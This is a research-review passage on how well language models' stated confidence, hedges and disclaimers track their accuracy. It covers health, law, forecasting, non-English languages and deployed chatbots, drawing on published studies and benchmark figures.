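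### Disclaimers and referrals

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health get a written answer without a confidence score. Two common forms of caution in these answers are disclaimers ("I am not a doctor") and referrals ("see your doctor").

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted disclaimers in replies to 500 health questions based on common internet searches. They submitted each question three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. The average share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4%, 7.5% and finally 0.97% for 2025 models.

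The decline is probably real, but its size depends on which models represent each year. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included disclaimers in 57.2% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Rates also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its replies about mental health but 0.3% of those about medicines.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three models from 2025 included almost none, but weighting all four equally would still give an average of about 10%.

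They did not count a recommendation to see a doctor as a disclaimer. With a broader definition, the result looks very different. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient questions to four models and rated the 908 replies on a five-level scale:

1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer
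3. advice to see a professional if symptoms persist or get worse
4. advice to see a professional
5. advice to see a professional urgently

They found that 97% of the replies indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which included no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, gave advice at the top two levels in 89% of its replies.

The questions also differed, since Reis and colleagues selected patients with undiagnosed symptoms who wanted advice. A referral is more natural there than in a reply about whether two medicines interact. Each reply received only its highest level, so the study does not show how many replies with a referral also had a disclaimer. GPT-4o rated the replies, and its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial.

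Other studies show that how often models add caveats depends on the type of task and the prompt. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of replies to text questions but only 28% of replies to image questions, though there were only five image questions per model. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* (2025) measured how often answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames blood vessels, included a disclaimer or a referral. The share ranged from 1.3% for GPT-4o with one prompt style to 77.3% for Gemini 1.5 with another.

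### Why a disclaimer is not a hedge

A hedge weakens a particular claim, whereas a standard disclaimer describes the source of the whole reply. A reply about a rash might contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Subject | Confidence in the diagnosis of eczema |
|---|---|---|
| "I am an AI and not a doctor." | The source of the advice | No specific information |
| "See a doctor if it spreads." | What the patient should do | No specific information |
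| "This is probably eczema." | The diagnosis | Moderately high |
| "It could also be ringworm, which a skin scraping would show." | An alternative diagnosis | Lower, with a way to find out |

A disclaimer that appears in every reply cannot help a reader find errors, and neither can a confidence score that never changes. A warning helps a reader judge an individual answer only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

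A constant disclaimer can still usefully remind the reader that the system makes mistakes and that no clinician has checked the advice. But it casts as much doubt on a well-established fact about a common medicine as on a guess about a mole. A later section covers how readers respond to such warnings.

Disclaimers and referrals vary mainly with how serious the problem looks. In Sharma and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer for 52% of the mammograms in the most suspicious category, compared with 34% of all mammograms. All four models in Reis and colleagues' study gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases. This is sensible medical advice, but it doesn't measure doubt, since a model may give an urgent referral for crushing chest pain because it is nearly certain that the patient needs emergency care.

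For the same reason, fewer disclaimers do not mean that models hedge less. A model could drop "I am not a doctor" and start writing "probably" where it is unsure, which would make its replies more informative. Sharma and colleagues did not measure hedging, and they suggest that future research examine whether disclaimers disappear more often when models are confident. They found that models with more accurate image diagnoses used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show whether any one model used disclaimers more often when it was likely to be wrong.

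### Expert audits of health answers

Experts can judge whole replies instead of counting phrases. HealthDay (2026) reports an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the replies and judged 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic.

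The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The differences between chatbots are also small for a sample of 50 replies each. ScienceAlert gives problem rates of 58% for Grok (29 replies), 52% for ChatGPT (26) and 50% for Meta AI (25).

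The audit offers only indirect evidence about confidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the chatbots as confident even when wrong, but reports that the experts scored accuracy and completeness. A false claim can be problematic whether the chatbot states it firmly or adds "I'm not sure", so the share of problematic replies is not a rate of overconfidence. To measure overconfidence, the experts would also have had to rate how certain each claim sounded and compare claims with the same rating. The refusal count is more direct evidence, since the chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions and so almost never refused to answer a misleading one.

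HealthBench tests models on health conversations, using scoring guides written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes the benchmark's 5,000 conversations and its panel of 262 physicians from 60 countries. Unlike a list of phrases, a scoring guide of this kind can take context into account. For example, it could reward a reply that asks about a fever before suggesting a cause, and penalise one that hedges a well-established drug warning.

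The survey reports that the leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year but remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. Worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average. A question such as "how long have you had the pain?" may remove uncertainty that the model would otherwise only express with a hedge.

A high HealthBench score is not evidence of good calibration. The score combines many qualities, so a model can improve it by giving fuller answers without hedging any better. Physicians' approval of a cautious phrase also doesn't show that claims with that phrase are right as often as the phrase implies, or that the model's internal confidence was low.

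### Cases with missing information or disputed evidence

An exam question normally contains all the information needed to answer it, lists the possible answers, and has one that the examiners accept. A patient's first message has none of these. The right response may be to ask a question, examine the patient or list possible causes, and a confidence score for one option does not measure whether any of these responses is right.

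Kim and colleagues made the exam format closer to clinical practice by including an option to seek more information in 53% of their questions. The test-taker then has to decide whether the facts are sufficient to act on. But the option itself hints that information may be missing, while in an open conversation the model has to detect this without help.

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) tests whether models recognise when a hospital record contains too little evidence for a firm diagnosis. The best model without special training scored 0.057 out of 1, while models trained for the task scored between 0.594 and 0.658. Models without this training also diagnosed only about a fifth of the cases correctly, so they struggled with the whole task, not just the uncertain cases. The improvement suggests that ordinary training had not taught this skill,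 though models could learn it.

Doctors often keep several diagnoses in mind and revise the list as results arrive. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a test of several models on 29 written cases. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis but weak at producing and keeping a broad list of alternatives. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes researchers who conclude that models "collapse prematurely into single answers", while clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them.

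A model's confidence in its leading diagnosis does not show what the alternatives are. Suppose a model gives a well-calibrated 95% probability that a headache comes from muscle tension. The patient can probably wait if the other 5% is migraine, but needs urgent tests if it is bleeding in the brain. ECE and the Brier score are the same in both cases because they depend only on the model's confidence in the leading answer and whether that answer was correct.

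Measuring calibration on individual patients also requires a reliable record of what was wrong with them. Gao and colleagues had physicians' reviews of the hospital charts, but the person writing an exam question chooses the answer. Exams also don't necessarily include common and rare diseases in realistic proportions, so a model calibrated on exam questions could still overestimate the chance of a rare disease in a family doctor's patients.

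Disputed evidence poses a different problem because there may be no accepted answer to score the model against. Suppose good trials have produced conflicting results on whether a supplement improves athletic performance. "It works" and "it doesn't work" would both overstate the evidence, while "the evidence is mixed" would be correct. A model might give that answer in all ten samples and have good reason to state it firmly. But a judge that scores wording could treat "mixed" as a hedge and conclude that the model sounds less confident than it is. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to score confidence in the claim about the evidence separately from confidence that the supplement works.

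## Law, forecasting and languages other than English

Some legal questions have an answer on record, such as whether a court ever decided a particular case. Others are disputed, such as whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Forecasting questions have no answer yet when the model replies. The standard a confidence score should match therefore depends on the type of question.

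### Questions about case law

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four models from 2023 on 14 kinds of question about US court cases. For nine kinds, they could check the answers against legal databases. These questions included whether a case exists, who wrote the opinion and whether one decision agrees with another. On the nine kinds, ECE was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but its ECE was almost twice that of GPT-3.5. Calibration was worse on complex questions and on cases from lower courts.

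No database lists the answers to the other five kinds of question, such as what legal rule a case established (its central holding). For these, Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and counted contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so the count gives a minimum error rate, which was 63% for central holdings. They did not treat agreement as evidence of correctness.

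### When the correct answer is missing

A lawyer looking for a precedent may not know whether a suitable one exists. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this situation with passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. Models had to choose the holding for which the court cited it. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six text-generating models and four decision models, which return a probability for each option, took the test. These are the results for two of each:

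| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when the correct holding was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev chose fewer wrong holdings than Gemini, but it also rejected many more correct ones. The text-generating models used little or no reasoning, so other settings might change their results.

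Demir trained Qwen3-8B to match Jev's probabilities, which cut its ECE from 0.504 to 0.025, but it still chose a holding in 31.2% of the questions where none was correct. A model can make such choices and still be calibrated if it gives them suitably low probabilities, so the user has to decide how low is too low. That decision depends on the consequences of each error, since an unnecessary "none" wastes some of a lawyer's time but a wrong citation can lead to sanctions.

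John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, measured stated confidence instead. They gave three consumer chatbots 60 contract disputes under Indian law and asked for a verdict on each, with a confidence score from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a score of at least 9 in 4 of the 60 cases (6.7%), Perplexity in 9 (15.0%) and Meta AI in 19 (31.7%). Chance could explain the difference between ChatGPT and Perplexity. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, and John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the chatbots' confidence.

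The chatbots' accuracy was only 50% to 70% on the ten cases about recent legal changes, mainly a 2018 law that limited judges' discretion over whether to enforce a contract. It was 80% to 100% in the two groups of cases on basic contract law that John and colleagues describe. They suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the new law, but they could not test this from the chatbots' answers.

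### Disputed readings of the law

One of the issues in those cases had no settled answer. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the 2018 law did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024. The best reply would have been that the point was unsettled, and a model could reasonably have said so with high confidence.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a US judge who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Such a test assumes the word has one correct meaning. If the word does not, "60% confident" could mean either that a reading has a 60% chance of being correct or that 60% of readers would accept it.

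*Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains why these percentages can differ. Suppose that 101 judges answer a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. About 60% of them will agree on the right answer, but the majority has about a 98% chance of being right, so the level of agreement greatly understates the chance of being correct. But if the question is how ordinary readers understand a word, the 60% agreement is itself the answer.

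Models seem to express more doubt about disputed questions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares their answers with those of three human annotators who read court opinions and dissents. The models were less certain on questions where the annotators agreed less. The models' doubt therefore rose on the right questions, but the comparison doesn't show whether it rose by the right amount.

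*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tests contract interpretation by hiding a clause from a real contract and asking models what it provided, so their answers can be checked against the original. Six models chose the right option 87% of the time across 119 contracts. Accuracy was about 94% when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market practice, but about 60% when it did not. A model classified the clauses, so this split is approximate. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of these they all chose the same wrong option.

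Repeated runs could also agree on an error. In a separate test about unsold bottles, 84 runs correctly identified what the hidden clause covered, but 81 of them gave the same wrong answer about the price. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that lawyers could present a model's probability for a reading as evidence in court, and the other side could challenge it. If that probability came from agreement among samples, it could be high for a wrong reading of the kind of unusual clause that leads to a lawsuit.

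### Why a forecast is scored differently

In forecasting, the answer is itself a probability, whereas in other tasks a confidence score usually accompanies the answer. A model that gives a 20% chance that UK growth will exceed 0.6% is fairly confident that growth will be 0.6% or lower. Once the official figure is published, researchers calculate the Brier score from the forecast and the outcome.

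One outcome says little about the quality of a forecast, because unlikely events sometimes happen. If an event has a true probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable, and only the second measures the forecaster's error. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

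Nobody knows q for real events, but researchers can estimate it in a simulation. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this with simulated worlds, including the strategy game Freeciv. On 750 Freeciv questions whose events were neither very likely nor very unlikely, the second term averaged 0.141 over 24 models, compared with 0.075 for always answering 50%. The researchers' choice of questions favoured the constant forecast. After they corrected for this, the figures were 0.143 and 0.096, so the models still did worse.

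*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that researchers also need to compare Brier scores for real events with the score of a constant forecast. Comparing forecasters who answered different questions requires a further adjustment. ForecastBench, a public ranking of forecasters, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, as described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

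*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 forecasting questions as of 1 July 2026. The models could search only material published before that date. The best model's squared error was about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, which implies a Brier score of about 0.17.

On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than the constant forecast of 50%. This does not by itself indicate poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always answers 75% or 25% will favor the wrong outcome on a quarter of the questions and score worse than the constant forecast on each of them.

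### Models and human forecasters

AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists ForecastBench's Brier scores from 2024, when superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records) scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best model scored 0.136, or 0.122 when it could see a crowd forecast. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

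The institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from its human forecasts, which date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection, though the company has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

A contest with current human forecasts gives a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The leading systems are usually specialised programs built around language models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

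Good Brier scores do not guarantee good calibration. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a program that adjusts a model's forecasts after the model makes them. The program improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, from 0.146 to 0.125, but AUROC rose only from 0.723 to 0.742, so much of the gain probably came from better calibration. The human baseline had a Brier score of 0.061.

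Models can be much worse at forecasting their own success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored 0.092. Selection may explain part of this overconfidence, because choosing the problems with the highest forecasts favours those the model overestimated. The model still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved.

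There is little evidence on whether a model's written reasoning matches the probability it gives in a forecast. Wang, Wang and Deng examined the models' research and found three recurring errors: relying on unofficial reports over newer official statements, following a public consensus that proved wrong, and applying correct evidence to the wrong case. These errors can make a forecast wrong even if the explanation and the probability agree. To test whether they agree, researchers could remove the probability from each explanation, ask readers what probability the text implies, and compare their answers with the model's.

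### Confidence in seven languages

Most research on how models express confidence uses English. Terranova and colleagues, whose results on instruction tuning appear above, also studied French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

The researchers first measured what hedges mean to native speakers. For each language, a model wrote 80 answers with different levels of certainty, and the researchers recruited ten people to give the lowest and highest chance of being correct that each answer implied. After they removed unreliable raters, seven to ten remained per language. The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high values to doubtful phrases, while Japanese speakers gave relatively low values to confident ones. The phrases were not exact translations of each other, so these differences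 could come from the wording as well as from how readers interpreted it.

Terranova and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to the ratings of each answer. To score new hedges, they used a program that finds the most similar rated phrases and averages their values. They then tested 23 versions of models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. They compared four signals, listed here from best to worst calibrated:

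1. the probability of the chosen option's letter
2. agreement among ten samples
3. hedges
4. numerical confidence

Hedges beat numerical confidence even though Terranova and colleagues scored them with the version of ECE for distributions, which may understate how well hedges did.

Asking for a hedge also made the token probabilities less calibrated. The option letter's probability had an average ECE of 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.28 when the prompt asked for a hedge and gave examples. Asking a model to express its confidence can therefore make a measure of its internal confidence less reliable.

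The signals ranked differently when the models answered in free text. Terranova and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models 500 questions per language without the answer options, and compared hedges with the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 25.1% | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.564 |
| Average token probability | 27.7% | 0.537 | 0.489 | 0.554 |

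Hedges did better, but neither signal was useful. A model that always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.19. The questions may also have been unsuitable because they were written for multiple choice. One example in the study's prompts, "Which of the following is true for all bases?", has no single answer without the options.

On multiple-choice questions, models had significantly better ECE, Brier scores and accuracy in English than in every other language except French. Their higher accuracy in English explains part of the difference in calibration, but language still had a significant effect after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The differences between languages were small but consistent for option probabilities and sampling, and less consistent for hedges and numerical confidence.

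These results may not apply to the largest models, especially since calibration improved with size. All seven languages also have plenty of training data, so the study provides little evidence about languages with less.

### What depends on the form of the question

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. The results on complex legal questions and open geometry problems fit this pattern. Comparing two domains or languages can therefore be misleading unless the questions are equally hard.

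The best source of a confidence score varies more. As in medicine, token probability works well when the answer is a single letter but not when it is longer. It can also do worse when the answer is itself a set of percentages. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites research by Meister and colleagues in which models estimated how opinions were distributed in a population. The percentages in the models' answers were closer to the real ones than those calculated from token probabilities.

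## What deployed chatbots show and hide about their uncertainty

A researcher can ask a model the same question ten times, read its token probabilities and score each claim separately, but a chatbot user gets one finished text that leaves out most of the information about the model's internal confidence. A link to a well-known newspaper can also make a weak answer look well supported. Generated answers reach a very large audience. *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results.

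### From the model to the screen

A chatbot normally shows a single sample. Suppose a model gives the right date in 80% of its samples and the same wrong date in the other 20%. Of a hundred users who ask, about eighty read the right date and twenty the wrong one, with no sign on screen that another answer was possible. A user can ask again, but three attempts would all give the same date about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52). The user also has to start a new conversation for each attempt, because within one conversation the earlier answer is part of the text the model continues.

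Consumer chatbots usually show their text without the token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues found that these probabilities flagged errors better than stated confidence did on medical exam questions, so users lose useful information about short answers when the probabilities are hidden. The probabilities would be less useful for a whole paragraph.

A chatbot's developer can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and is often hidden from the user. The developer might use it to request short replies, a friendly tone or a clear recommendation. Each of these can remove signs of doubt, since hedges and conditions take up space and make a recommendation less clear. Instructions to hedge should add signs of doubt, but in the tests described earlier they improved faithfulness only modestly.

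Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The program adds passages from the search results to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them, often with links. This can fill gaps in the model's knowledge, but it makes agreement among sampled answers harder to interpret. If a passage contains an out-of-date figure, ten sampled answers may all repeat it. Their agreement then shows that the passage was clear, but it is little evidence that the figure is still right.

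The links also make the answer seem more authoritative. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports a survey that ties trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. But an answer can cite a reliable source and still misreport it. The BBC and 22 other public media organisations gave chatbots access to their content and asked about specific stories. According to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, about 45% of the answers contained errors. The test predates the current models, which may do better.

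Long answers mix reliable and less reliable claims. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, of which 15 have a 99% chance of being right and five have a 70% chance. On average it contains 1.65 errors, 1.5 of them among the five less reliable claims. A reader who knew which five those were could find about 90% of the errors by checking a quarter of the claims. If all 20 claims sound equally firm, the reader can't tell which five to check and has to check all 20 or trust the whole answer.

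Finally, a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name or appearance, and the new model may behave differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in a test that involves answering questions about software, GPT-6.2 Sol omitted key facts more often than its predecessor and scored 14 points lower. A user who has learned how far to trust a chatbot's "probably" may have to relearn this after an update.

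### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. The first version listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour. The same list included being "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which can conflict with expressing uncertainty because every caveat makes an answer longer. A 2025 version classed expressing uncertainty as a guideline, the weakest level of instruction, which developers and users could override.

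OpenAI replaced that approach on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. In this report's terms, that requires faithful calibration.

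Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new Spec also drops most of the earlier style rules. Developers can still direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, so two products built on the same model may express doubt differently.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Uncertainty has plenty of these. For example, deciding how a model should word a claim that it would repeat in seven samples out of ten is much harder than agreeing that it should admit ignorance of an unknowable fact.

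Anthropic has a comparable document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence.

Such rules describe what a company wants its models to do, so we need measurements to find out whether the models follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the updated Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

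### Full Fact's daily test

Full Fact tests chatbots much as a user would encounter them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. At one answer a day, each model would have answered each question about 70 times. According to Disrupts' trade news item *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, Full Fact tested five models.

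For the first report, the team scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some were simple factual queries, and others concerned disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team used five criteria:

- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
- transparency: whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, admits its limitations and separates fact from opinion
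- timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when it may not be
- consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings of the question
- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation

The models answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. In a few cases a model was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. The models varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

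Several models gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hedging would not fix this kind of error. For example, patients pay for prescriptions in England but not in Scotland or Wales. Telling someone in the UK exactly that would be firm and correct, while "you probably have to pay" would be a poor answer. In tests by the consumer group Which?, Microsoft's Copilot made a similar error when it told users that they are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed, although this depends on the circumstances.

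Outdated answers also need more than a hedge, because a model may give the same old figure in every sample. A date is more helpful than "probably", since a reader who sees "the limit was £500 in 2024" knows to check whether it has changed.

The consistency criterion comes closest to a test of faithful calibration in a live product. A chatbot that gives a firm answer on Sunday and a different firm answer on Monday falls short of the standard that Yona, Geva and Matias set for confident wording, whichever answer is right. Full Fact's scores don't measure this failure directly, because communicating uncertainty is only one part of the transparency criterion. A chatbot could do well on the other parts by citing good sources while giving no sign that its answer might change. To test faithfulness, the team would have to rate how certain each answer sounded and compare the ratings for stable and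 unstable answers.

### Which causes have evidence from live products

A chatbot's answer may change between Sunday and Monday because the model drew a different sample, the search found different pages, the company updated the model or its system prompt, or the facts changed. One answer a day is not enough to identify the cause for certain, but the pattern over ten weeks can help. If a chatbot is wrong on 35 scattered days out of 70, sampling is the most likely explanation. If it is wrong for the first 35 days and right for the next 35, something in the product or on the web probably changed.

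Asking several times on the same day would be a better test. Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer in six out of ten attempts on both Sunday and Monday. The variation then comes from sampling, or from something else that changes within a day. If it is right in none of ten attempts on Sunday and all ten on Monday, sampling alone cannot explain the difference.

Some evidence from live products directly supports the role of retrieval. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. For instance, most of the models it asked wrongly said that an AI-generated image of an aircraft cabin window was real. Some chatbots corrected their answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. The most natural explanation in those cases is that a new source had appeared on the web, although nobody switched off search to check.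 Because the trial concentrated on false claims, the 39 errors do not show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong.

The live tests also show directly that chatbots leave out conditions and present old information as current, but they don't show why. The same unqualified answer could come from a system prompt instruction to be brief, a retrieved page about England, or post-training that favours plain assertion.

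The evidence for the other causes comes mainly from experiments outside the products. Researchers have shown that repeated samples disagree, that token probabilities can flag errors, and that prompts and reward models affect how much a model hedges. It is reasonable to expect the same in a chatbot built on such a model, but the size of each effect is unknown. An outsider could estimate the product's effect by sending the same questions to the chatbot and to the same version of the model through its programming interface, with no system prompt and no search. The company could go further and change the system prompt and search one at a time.

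### How often leading models guess

Companies and testers publish more figures on whether models answer than on how they word their answers. AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test discussed earlier, records how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Its first version had 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy for leading models, so its results do not describe everyday use.

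The "hallucination rate" varied widely between models in results from October and November 2026. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis reported in October that the rate was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, both at high effort.

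The rate covers only the questions that the model got wrong, got partly right or declined, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. The test's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can work out the overall share of wrong answers by subtracting the score from the accuracy. The table includes Claude Fable 5.2, using its score of 67 and accuracy of 79% from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

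| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to guess at. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable in accuracy, so its accuracy must be between 65% and 79%. Its hallucination rate was 59%, so it gave wrong answers to between about 12% and 20% of all questions.

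Which model is better for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon gives about seven fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Fable, but also 21 fewer correct ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

Carbon's rate also varied with its effort setting, from 4% at medium to 11% at high, so two products that use the same model could differ in how often they guess. The increase with effort is consistent with earlier research that Yona, Geva and Matias cite, in which longer reasoning often led models to make more factual errors and abstain less.

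They argue that most progress on factual questions has come from increases in models' knowledge, and little from better recognition of its limits. The history of AA-Omniscience partly supports this. When the test began in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable now scores 67 on a harder set of questions, yet it still guesses on more than half of those it does not get right. The Gemini 4 models have a much lower rate, but the published figures do not show how many of the questions they declined they would have answered correctly.

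Yona, Geva and Matias also think that companies are often unwilling to give up correct answers to avoid errors. On SimpleQA Verified, another set of short factual questions, most leading models seldom declined, and those that declined more often also gave fewer correct answers. A high guessing rate may therefore reflect a product decision, as well as the model's limits and marking schemes that reward guessing.

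Companies can define "hallucination rate" differently. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the company's own rate for the model changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis gives 50% for the same model. Both figures could be right if they are percentages of different sets of questions. A model that answers 96 of 100 easy questions correctly, gets two wrong and declines two is wrong on 2% of all questions but on 50% of those it did not get right.

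These rates do not measure expressed confidence, because AA-Omniscience sorts responses into correct, partly correct, wrong and not attempted, with no separate category for hedged answers. A model with a rate of 4% could state its few errors with complete certainty while one with a rate of 59% hedges every guess. Another Artificial Analysis test, AA-PersonalityBench, describes how models communicate but does not score whether they are correct.

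## What readers infer from confident and hedged answers

A chatbot's wording can match its internal confidence and still mislead, because readers decide for themselves what "probably" or "85% confident" means. They also judge an answer by features that may be unrelated to its accuracy, such as its length. Researchers study perceived confidence by varying the wording of answers and measuring what people then believe or do.

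### Trust, reliance and discrimination

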